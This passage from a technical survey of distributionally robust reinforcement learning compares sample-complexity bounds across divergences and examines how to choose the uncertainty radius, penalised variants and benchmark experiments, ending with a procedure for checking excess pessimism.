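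The proof guarantees that the regression weights reflect the shrunken range only after about $d^{15}H^{12}$ episodes. The offline theorem has a milder version of this problem, since even with the best possible coverage it requires $K$ to exceed order $d^3H^6$, or about $1.6\times10^{13}$ episodes. By that point the rate gives an error of 0.006 for $\rho$ near 0 and 0.0003 at $\rho=0.5$, so the radius changes the number of episodes needed only when the target error is below about 0.006.

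Clipping at the known range looks better on this measure. Under the same assumptions, the clipped version of DR-LSVI-UCB would need about $10^7$ episodes at $\rho=0.5$ and $2.5\times10^8$ at $\rho=0.1$. Its start-up phase lasts on the order of $d^2$ episodes, or roughly a million with the constants in the proof.

The published experiments do not test how the radius affects the amount of data needed. Liu and colleagues ran We-DRIVE-U for 200 episodes on a problem with three steps, where the range cannot exceed 3 whatever the radius. They also set the radius to zero for every factor except one at the first step, so values at later steps did not shrink.

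### Other distances

Results for finite state spaces give a clearer comparison between distances. In these the learner can query a simulator for any state and action, values are discounted by $\gamma$, and the ordinary cost is of order $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ samples for $S$ states and $A$ actions. For TV, Shi and colleagues proved in 2023 that the cost is

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\,\min\Big\{\frac1\rho,\frac1{1-\gamma}\Big\},$$

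with a matching lower bound. It equals the ordinary cost up to $\rho=1-\gamma$ and falls as $1/\rho$ after that. The linear rate corresponds to a number of episodes that falls as $1/\rho^2$. This steeper fall partly reflects the loose starting point, since the argument about total variance would remove one power of $\min\{1/\rho,H\}$.

For chi-square, the 2023 bounds rise with the radius. In 2026, Wang and colleagues gave the first lower bounds for KL that cover every radius, together with tighter upper bounds. The table shows these bounds as multiples of the number of samples that ordinary reinforcement learning needs, for $\gamma=0.95$ and a smallest positive transition probability of $p_{\min}=0.1$. It gives both the lower and upper bounds where they differ.

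| Distance | $\rho=0.01$ | $\rho=0.1$ | $\rho=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chi-square | 1.2 to 3 | 3 to 7 | 11 to 15 |
| KL | 1 to 3 | 2 to 14 | 16 to 29 |

The same radius allows a different amount of change under each distance, so comparing rows reveals little about which distance needs fewer samples for a given level of protection. Whether the number of samples rises or falls with the radius within each row is more informative. A chi-square or KL adversary multiplies the probabilities of bad outcomes, so it also multiplies any error in estimating them, and rare outcomes are the hardest to estimate. The range of values doesn't shrink to compensate, because the adversary can't move probability to the worst state from every state.

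With a KL uncertainty set, learning needs no more samples than the ordinary problem when $\rho$ is below both $(1-\gamma)^2$ and $p_{\min}$, which earlier upper bounds did not establish. The number rises at intermediate radii, and beyond $\rho=1$ the bounds contain a factor of $e^\rho$. At $\rho=\log(1/p_{\min})$, which is 2.3 in the example, the number drops to its lowest level, of order $SA/p_{\min}$, and no longer depends on $\varepsilon$. From that radius on, the robust value depends only on the worst possible path, so the learner has to find out which next states are possible but not how probable they are. A next state with probability 0.1 has less than a 1 in 30,000 chance of being missed in 100 samples.

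Little of this carries over to linear models:

| Distance | Finite state spaces with a simulator | Linear models |
|---|---|---|
| TV | Cost falls with the radius; upper and lower bounds match | Same direction for $d$-rectangular sets, given full coverage or exploratory features; powers of $H$ unsettled online |
| Chi-square | Cost rises; bounds nearly match | An upper bound from 2025 for offline linear mixtures also rises |
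| KL | Cost rises, then collapses | Upper bounds contain $e^{H/\underline\lambda}$ or are unreliable at small radii |

The chi-square bound for linear mixtures grows as $H^2+\sqrt\rho H^3$. At $H=50$, going from a tiny radius to $\rho=0.1$ multiplies the number of episodes by about 280, if coverage stays the same. We cannot determine from an upper bound alone whether the problem or the proof causes this increase. The two lower bounds for $d$-rectangular models, one online and one offline, are for TV rather than chi-square.

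The KL bounds for linear models are even less informative about the effect of the radius. Several go to infinity as $\rho$ approaches 0, but Wang and colleagues show that in finite state spaces this divergence is an artifact of the proofs. The collapse at large radii has no obvious counterpart in linear models, because there may be no smallest probability $p_{\min}$ when there are infinitely many next states.

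### Several players

The same factor appears in robust Markov games, where several players act in one environment and each guards against its own ambiguity set. The usual goal is a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint random plan that no player can improve on by committing in advance to a strategy of its own. For online learning with linear features and TV sets, the 2025 paper on online Markov games mentioned earlier has an average error of order

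$$\frac{dH\min\{H,\,1/\rho_{\min}\}}{\sqrt K},$$

where $\rho_{\min}$ is the smallest radius among the players. This is the single-player rate. The player with the smallest radius determines the cost because that player's values have the widest range.

Here $d$ can be very large because the features describe joint actions. A tabular game has one feature for each state and each combination of actions, and five players with ten actions each have 100,000 combinations. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) gives each player separate features for its own actions, so $d$ no longer grows exponentially with the number of players. With a simulator, the algorithm needs on the order of $H^9d^3/\varepsilon^4$ samples. Online, its average error is on the order of $dA_{\max}H^2/\sqrt K$, where $A_{\max}$ is the largest number of actions any one player has.

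Neither bound contains the radius. This is probably a limitation of the proofs, because a player facing a TV ball can still be sent to its worst state with probability $\rho$, and the derivation of range shrinkage still holds. Gai and Shi list an earlier tabular algorithm for the same type of set whose sample complexity contains $\min\{H,1/\rho_{\min}\}$.

With many players, the gain from separate features far outweighs the missing radius factor. For five players with ten actions each, $H=50$ and $\rho_{\min}=0.1$, separate features reduce the error bound by a factor of 1,000 in a tabular game, while the missing radius factor raises it by a factor of 5. With two players, $dA_{\max}$ is as large as the number of joint features, so separate features don't reduce the bound, and the missing factor still raises it. The two online bounds also assume different access to data. The 2025 algorithm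 plays only in the nominal environment and assumes that the lowest robust value is zero. Gai and Shi drop that assumption, but their learner must collect episodes from perturbed environments inside the ambiguity set, which is possible with an adjustable simulator but not with a fixed one.

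## Choosing the radius and checking for excess pessimism

The bounds so far take the radius $\rho$ as given, but a designer has to choose it. If $\rho$ is too small, the guarantee does not cover the real environment. If it is too large, the policy gives up reward to guard against events that will never happen.

### Why worst cases overshoot

The adversary can use the TV radius at every step, so even a small radius adds up over a run. With a radius of 0.05, it diverts the robot at least once in 50 steps with probability $1-0.95^{50}$, or about 92%. An engineer who expects a diversion in one 50-step run out of twenty should use a per-step radius of about 0.001.

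The adversary also combines errors that may never occur together. Suppose ten independent factors each have a 5% chance of being as bad as the edge of their ball. The probability that all ten are that bad at once is about $10^{-13}$, yet the robust value of a $d$-rectangular set is computed as if they were. Yu and Xu (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes*, attribute the conservatism of ordinary robust models to leaving out this kind of information, since a set specifies which kernels are possible but not what the designer knows about how likely they are.

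A single radius also treats well-known and poorly known parts of the model alike. If an engineer has measured the robot's motors precisely but knows little about the floor, a radius large enough to cover the uncertainty about the floor also lets the adversary weaken the motors. *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (2025) makes a related point about one-step problems, where sets of all distributions within some distance are large and lead to overly conservative policies. It places the uncertainty on individual conditional distributions instead.

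### What robustness can cost in the nominal model

A pessimistic prediction does no harm unless it changes the policy. The cost to look at is the reward that the robust policy gives up if the environment turns out to be the nominal one. Let $\pi^0$ be the best policy for the nominal model and $\pi^\rho$ the best robust policy, and take all values at the starting state. Then

$$V^{\pi^0,P^0}-V^{\pi^\rho,P^0}\;\le\;V^{\pi^0,P^0}-V^{\pi^\rho,\rho}\;\le\;V^{\pi^0,P^0}-V^{\pi^0,\rho}\;\le\;\frac{\rho H(H-1)}{2}.$$

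The first inequality holds because the nominal kernel is in the set, so no policy's robust value exceeds its nominal value. The second holds because $\pi^\rho$ has the highest robust value of all policies. The third follows from the calculation in the section on misspecification, with $\rho$ in place of $\zeta$. This calculation applies to TV balls defined separately for each state-action pair and to $d$-rectangular TV sets, since both keep every next-state distribution within $\rho$ of the nominal one. If the learned policy has suboptimality $\varepsilon$, the bound on its nominal loss increases by $\varepsilon$.

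The last bound is simple but weak. At $H=50$ it is 12.25 for $\rho=0.01$, and it exceeds the largest possible total reward once $\rho$ is above 0.041. The tighter formula of Lobel and Parr gives 10.5 at $\rho=0.01$ and 40 at $\rho=0.1$. The second-to-last bound, which is the drop in the ordinary policy's value under its own worst case, is more useful. A designer can estimate it before training any robust policy, and it is small whenever the ordinary policy is already robust.

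### An example with two paths

Suppose a robot has 50 steps and must choose between two paths at the start. The late path pays nothing for ten steps and then 1 per step from step 11. The early path pays 0.5 per step from step 1. In the simulator the robot never breaks, so the paths are worth 40 and 25. There is a fail state, and a TV adversary of radius $\rho$ breaks the robot with probability $\rho$ at each step. The robust values are

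$$\sum_{h=11}^{50}(1-\rho)^{h-1}=\frac{(1-\rho)^{10}-(1-\rho)^{50}}{\rho}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac12\cdot\frac{1-(1-\rho)^{50}}{\rho}.$$

| Radius | Late path | Early path | Robust choice | Nominal reward given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 25 | Late | 0 |
| 0.02 | 22.6 | 15.9 | Late | 0 |
| 0.05 | 10.4 | 9.2 | Late | 0 |
| 0.06 | 8.2 | 8.0 | Late | 0 |
| 0.07 | 6.5 | 7.0 | Early | 15 |
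| 0.1 | 3.4 | 5.0 | Early | 15 |

The nominal reward lost to robustness is zero up to a radius of about 0.063 and then jumps to 15, so a designer who moves from 0.06 to 0.07 as a precaution loses more than a third of the nominal reward. At $\rho=0.1$ the general argument bounds the loss by $40-3.4=36.6$, more than twice the actual loss.

Whether the early path is worth losing 15 in the simulator depends on what the radius is meant to represent. If the real robot breaks with probability 0.1 at every step, the early path earns about 1.5 more than the late path. If it breaks with probability 0.02 at every step, the early path earns 6.7 less. If only one step is dangerous, with a 0.1 chance of breaking the robot, the late path still earns at least 36 and the early path at most 25. For a designer who thinks the real environment is either the simulator or the full worst case at $\rho=0.1$, the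 early path has the higher expected reward only if the worst case is more than 91% likely.

### Setting the radius from data

The most direct way to choose the radius is to measure the shift in past deployments. TV distance is the largest difference in any event's probability between two distributions, so the difference in a single failure rate gives a lower limit. If the simulated robot breaks in 1% of steps and the real one in 4%, the distance is at least 0.03. If the change in how often the robot breaks is the only one that matters to the reward, 0.03 is also a sensible radius.

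Measuring the whole distance is much harder. If we compare the frequencies of 1,000 real transitions with a nominal distribution over 100 equally likely next states, sampling noise alone produces a TV distance of about 0.12 on average, even if nothing has changed. Measurement therefore works best when a few observable events determine the reward and there are records from several deployments. It helps little with a first deployment or when the future differs from the past.

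The shift may also vary with conditions that the designer can observe, such as the weather. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), which concerns robust optimisation outside reinforcement learning, sets the radius to a high quantile of the forecast error under current conditions. It trains the radius with the pinball loss

$$\ell_\tau(e,\rho)=(\tau-1\{e\le\rho\})(e-\rho),$$

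where $e$ is the observed error. At $\tau=0.9$, an error costs 0.9 for each unit by which it exceeds the radius, and an excessive radius costs 0.1 per unit. The average loss is lowest when the radius covers 90% of errors. The full training objective also contains a term that discourages large radii and one for the quality of the resulting decisions. For a robot, the same idea would give a larger radius on wet days, provided that the records include enough of them.

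The radius can also be based on statistical confidence. Grand-Clément suggests setting it for each transition according to how often that transition appears in the data. If the resulting set includes the true kernel with probability 95%, the policy earns at least its robust value with that probability. This suits a stable environment with little data but, as explained earlier, gives no lasting protection against a change of floor.

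Confidence radii from theorems also tend to be larger than they need to be to cover the estimation error. In the simulations in *Minimax Optimality for Factored Optimal-Transport Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026), the theoretical radius for an estimated robust reward was at least 2.79 times the 95th percentile of the actual error in every case tested. In one case, the radius was 0.78 and the 95th percentile was 0.26. Both shrink at about $1/\sqrt m$ in the number of samples $m$, so more data leaves the ratio roughly unchanged, and shrinking the theoretical radius to the size of the actual error takes about eight times as many samples. The ratio may differ elsewhere, because these were one-step problems and the bound has to hold for any reward distribution.

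Chenreddy and Delage avoid such constants by sizing the set from the learner's own estimates. Their method draws many plausible vectors of Q-values for the actions in a state, computes their mean and covariance, and builds an ellipsoid just large enough to cover a chosen share of them. A common alternative is a box, which uses the lowest sampled value of each action separately. Suppose two actions have values 6 and 4 in one sample, and 4 and 6 in another. A policy that picks either action with equal probability is worth 5 in both samples, but the box combines the two low values and gives 4. An ellipsoid that follows the correlation gives 5. The method's accuracy depends on how well the samples represent the real uncertainty.

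### Separate radii for factors and steps

A designer who knows where the model is weak can use a larger radius there. Liu and Xu note that their online algorithm, DR-LSVI-UCB, accepts a separate radius $\rho_{h,i}$ for each step $h$ and factor $i$. The only change to the algorithm is to use $\rho_{h,i}$ in the search for each factor's ceiling, and the error bound stays the same.

In the two-path example, suppose the late path crosses familiar ground and gets a radius of 0.02, while the early path crosses unfamiliar ground and gets a radius of 0.1. The late path then has a robust value of 22.6 and the early path has 5.0, so the robot takes the late path. With a radius of 0.1 for both paths, it would have taken the early path across the unfamiliar ground.

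Setting the radii is difficult because there are many of them, 490 when $d=10$ and $H=50$. A factor with a radius of zero has no protection. The engineer must also be able to interpret the factors, which is doubtful if they came from an automatic factorisation of the data.

### Penalties in place of hard limits

Instead of forbidding departures beyond $\rho$, Tang and colleagues charge the adversary for every departure. Their algorithm, Regularized Robust Pessimistic Value Iteration (R2PVI), learns from logged data and replaces the worst case of each factor with

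$$w_{h,i}=\inf_{\mu}\big\{\mathbb E_{\mu}[V_{h+1}]+\lambda D(\mu,\mu_{h,i}^0)\big\}.$$

A small $\lambda$ penalizes departures from the nominal model only lightly, which makes the adversary strong. The penalty at a state-action pair is the feature-weighted average of the factors' penalties, so the Q-function stays linear in the features.

R2PVI works like DRPVI, the hard-limit algorithm for logged data, except in how it estimates $w_h$. TV and KL need no search, and for TV a single ridge regression on next-step values clipped at $\hat V_{\min}+\lambda$ is enough. Chi-square still needs a search for each factor to find the ceiling $\alpha$ that maximises the clipped mean minus $1/(4\lambda)$ times the clipped variance.

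The penalised value supports a guarantee of its own. It is a minimum over all kernels that the features can express, with the charge included. If every factor of the real environment lies within distance $D$ of its nominal counterpart, then

$$V_1^{\pi,P}(s_1)\;\ge\;V_1^{\pi,\lambda}(s_1)-\lambda(H-1)D .$$

The penalty's guarantee holds for every $D$ at once, so it weakens gradually as the shift grows, whereas a ball gives no guarantee outside its radius. This makes a penalty attractive when the right radius is unknown. However, $V_1^{\pi,\lambda}$ is not a lower bound on the policy's return in a changed environment.

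A suitable $\lambda$ is also hard to choose, since it is a penalty measured in units of reward. In the two-path example, a TV adversary incurs a penalty of $\lambda$ for breaking the robot with certainty, which it does whenever the remaining reward exceeds $\lambda$. The late path is then worth $\min\{40,\lambda\}$ and the early path $\min\{25,\lambda+0.5\}$, so the choice flips at $\lambda=25$. Tang and colleagues compare $\lambda$ to $1/\rho$, which is right about the direction, but with a ball the choice flipped at $1/\rho\approx16$, so a designer cannot simply convert one scale into the other.

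The error bounds have the same structure as DRPVI's. The logged data must cover what the best policy would visit under every kernel whose factors satisfy $D(\mu_i,\mu_{h,i}^0)\le\max_s V_{h+1}(s)/\lambda$, because the penalty for a larger departure would exceed any reduction in value the adversary could achieve. For TV, this condition excludes no kernels when $\lambda$ is below $\max_s V_{h+1}(s)$, since TV distance never exceeds 1. Tang and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same coverage term for all three divergences, so better analysis will not remove it.

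With such coverage, the suboptimality in penalised value is of order $d^2H^2/\sqrt K$ for TV and $\sqrt\lambda\,e^{H/\lambda}d^2H^{3/2}/\sqrt K$ for KL. Lowering $\lambda$ strengthens the KL adversary but makes the learning guarantee much weaker. At $H=50$, the exponential factor rises from 2.7 for $\lambda=50$ to about 22,000 for $\lambda=5$.

### Averaging over possible environments

A Bayesian designer puts a probability distribution on the possible kernels and maximises the average return. Soft-robust objectives lie between this average and the worst case. Yu and Xu's version assumes that the designer can only bound the distribution, for example by saying that the parameters lie in a small region with probability at least 0.9 and in a larger one for certain. The policy maximises expected reward under the worst distribution that meets the bounds. Regions may be nested or disjoint, and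 the designer can add known means or variances. With a single region of probability 1, this is the ordinary robust problem.

Suppose the engineers in the two-path example are at least 90% sure that the robot's probability of breaking is at most 0.02 per step, and certain that it is at most 0.1. If this probability is drawn anew at each step, only its mean matters, and the worst mean is $0.9\times0.02+0.1\times0.1=0.028$. The late path is then worth 18.3 and the early path 13.5. The hard radius of 0.1 favored the early path because it didn't account for the engineers' 90% confidence in the 0.02 bound.

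In simulations of machine replacement and path planning, Yu and Xu found that this approach outperformed the nominal policy, the ordinary robust policy and an earlier version that allowed only nested regions. It works best with enough past deployments, or good enough experts, to supply the probabilities. But it guarantees a good average return but no minimum. If the robot does break with probability 0.1 throughout, the late path earns 3.4 instead of 5.0.

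Their method also assumes a finite state space and parameters that are independent across states. A floor that is equally slippery everywhere violates the independence assumption. With only two paths, we can easily average over a shared figure directly, which gives 20.7 for the late path and 14.8 for the early one. In general, though, such links between states make the problem intractable.

### Experiments on a small linear MDP

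Most tests of these methods use a problem that Liu and Xu introduced in 2024. It has three steps, five states, 16 actions and four features. Each action sets the probability $B$ of moving directly to a goal state. $B$ lies between $0.3-\|\xi\|_1$ and $0.3+\|\xi\|_1$, where $\|\xi\|_1$ is 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. Otherwise the learner moves to a middle state and can try again, apart from a 0.001 probability of moving to the fail state. The first step gives no reward. After that, the reward per step is 1 in the goal state, 0 in the fail state and $B$ in the other states. In the shifted environments, a first-step move to the goal ends in the fail state with probability $q$.

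The ordinary learner (LSVI-UCB) and the robust one (DR-LSVI-UCB) were trained in the unshifted environment, and their rewards were averaged over 100 test runs for values of $q$ between 0 and 1. The ordinary learner did better than the robust one under small shifts and much worse under moderate and large ones.

The problem is small enough to solve exactly. Let $b=0.3+\|\xi\|_1$ be the largest possible $B$. After the first step the goal is worth 2 and the middle state $b(3-b)$. The ordinary policy starts with the action that makes $B$ largest, and a cautious policy starts with the one that makes it smallest. Ignoring the 0.001, their returns are:

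| $\lVert\xi\rVert_1$ | Ordinary policy | Cautious policy | The cautious policy is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $1.424-0.8q$ | $1.232-0.4q$ | $q>0.48$ |
| 0.2 | $1.625-q$ | $1.325-0.2q$ | $q>0.375$ |
| 0.3 | $1.776-1.2q$ | $1.44$ | $q>0.28$ |

For $\|\xi\|_1=0.3$, caution loses 0.34 with no shift and gains 0.86 at $q=1$. Liu and Xu's formula for the crossing point simplifies to $1-b$, which is 0.4 here, but this value does not match the transitions and rewards they specify.

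In this experiment, Liu and Xu set $\rho_{1,4}=0.5$ for the factor that leads to the goal at the first step, and every other radius to zero. The test environments differ from the training environment at exactly that factor and step. With one TV radius for all factors and steps, the adversary would multiply the values of the goal and the middle state by almost the same amount, about $1-\rho$. The goal would therefore stay more valuable, and the ordinary first action would remain optimal at every radius below 0.999. The experiment shows that a well-placed radius can help, but not that a designer who cannot locate the shift would benefit.

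Liu and Xu also tried $\rho_{1,4}=0.3$ and $0.4$ and found that robustness increased gradually with the radius. In the exact solution, robustness jumps, as in the two-path example, because the cautious action becomes optimal when $\rho_{1,4}$ passes the threshold for $q$ in the table. A radius of 0.3 therefore changes the policy only for $\|\xi\|_1=0.3$. The gradual increase probably reflects imperfect learning from few episodes.

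### The R2PVI tests and later runs

Tang and colleagues adapted this problem to logged data, using 100 episodes of uniformly random actions. They compared R2PVI with PEVI, a pessimistic but non-robust learner. PEVI did better under small shifts and R2PVI under large ones, and a smaller $\lambda$ made R2PVI's policy more robust. They then fixed one shifted environment and varied $\lambda$ for R2PVI and $\rho$ for DRPVI. As these parameters increased, the average rewards moved in opposite directions over about the same range. They take this as confirmation that penalties and hard limits are equivalent.

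This is weak confirmation because the return in this problem depends mostly on the first action. Any two methods that move from the ordinary action to the cautious one will therefore cover the same range of rewards.

It is also unclear why R2PVI became cautious. With the same $\lambda$ for every factor, as in its definition, the exact solution never prefers the cautious action. A TV penalty clips the values of the goal and the middle state at the same level, so it can make them nearly equal but cannot reverse their order. A KL or chi-square adversary cannot change the move to the goal, because the nominal factor leads there with certainty. In the TV version, clipping may make the two actions nearly equal in value, so that the choice depends on the penalty for scarce data. That penalty is larger for the ordinary action, because random actions produce fewer moves to the goal.

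*Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* repeated the online test in 2025 with 100 training episodes and two more non-robust baselines, OPPO and Optimistic NPG. DR-RPO, which keeps the policy near a reference policy, was more robust than the non-robust methods and about as robust as DR-LSVI-UCB. With a TV penalty, it beat LSVI-UCB, OPPO and Optimistic NPG at penalty coefficients of 0.1, 1 and 2. At a coefficient of 2, the adversary has nothing to gain because no state has a value above 2 after the first step. DR-RPO's advantage there must therefore come from something else, such as the randomness of a policy that stays near a uniform reference.

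A reference policy that always starts with the cautious action made DR-RPO more robust, especially at small radii, with almost no benefit at radii of 0.3 and 0.5. But this policy already builds in the right choice for the shifted environments, which a designer would not normally know.

### The American put option

The second standard test is an option to sell at a price of 100. In Liu and Xu's version, the market price starts between 95 and 105 and rises or falls by 2% at each of ten steps. Exercising the option when the market price is $s$ earns $\max\{0,100-s\}$ and ends the episode. The probability of a rise is 0.5 in the training environment and ranges from 0.15 to 0.85 across the test environments, so the test environments differ from training by a TV distance of up to 0.35 per step.

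Suppose the price is 98. Selling now earns 2. Waiting one step and then selling earns 0.04 after a rise and 3.96 after a fall, which also averages 2 in training. Waiting earns 0.63 on average if the probability of a rise is 0.85, and 3.37 if it is 0.15. A robust learner is trained to do well when prices rise, so it tends to sell early.

With 20 price features, DR-LSVI-UCB's rewards varied less across the test environments than the ordinary learner's and were higher when the probability of a price rise was far above 0.5. The 2025 runs of DR-RPO showed a similar pattern. The theory does not cover these problems, because the features do not sum to one and do not reproduce the price dynamics exactly. The results suggest that the algorithms tolerate some feature error, at least with two actions and a one-dimensional price.

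Tang and colleagues compared computing times on a 20-step version, averaged over five training runs. With TV and KL penalties, R2PVI took about as long as the non-robust PEVI. DRPVI and DRVI-L took longer because they search for each factor's worst case separately. For each $\lambda$ tested, some radius gave DRPVI almost the same rewards as R2PVI. The shorter computing time is the firmest experimental result for penalties, since it follows directly from the formulas.

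None of these problems lasts more than 20 steps, so they reveal little about the pessimism that builds up over long horizons.

### A procedure for checking a radius

A designer can look for excess pessimism before deployment as follows.

1. Train an ordinary policy with the same features, data and penalty for scarce data. Estimate its nominal value and its worst-case value at each candidate radius. The difference limits what robustness can cost, apart from learning error. If it is small, the choice of radius matters little.
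2. Train robust policies at several radii, for example 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, with several random seeds each. If the nominal return drops sharply between two radii, try values in between.
3. Build shifted simulators from physical causes such as lower friction, slower motors or a heavier load, in several sizes, singly and together. Do not generate them from the ambiguity set, which would favour the robust policies by design. Keep some of them aside until the radius is final.
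4. Plot each policy's nominal return against its return in the shifted simulators. Discard any policy that another one beats on both. Among the rest, choose the smallest radius that meets the required return under shift.
5. If there is a fail state, add an ordinary policy trained with a discount factor of $1-\rho$. Part of the effect of a TV ball is discounting, and in the two-path example it is the whole effect. If this baseline does as well as the robust policy, the ambiguity set is adding nothing.

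The designer should test the features first, because no radius makes up for a missing feature. One can fit the regression for next-step values on part of the data and compute the errors on the rest, separately for groups that the features may fail to distinguish, such as wet and dry floors. In the earlier example, the fast gait had a predicted fall probability of 0.1 on both floors, but the actual probability was 0.15 on wet floors and 0.05 on dry ones. With 400 recorded steps on each floor, the standard errors are below 0.02, so the gap of 0.05 between predicted and actual probabilities is easy to see. The designer should then refit the regression on data from each shifted simulator. If the errors within groups remain small, the features can express that shift, and a $d$-rectangular set can contain it. If the errors grow, the designer needs a new feature for whatever changed.
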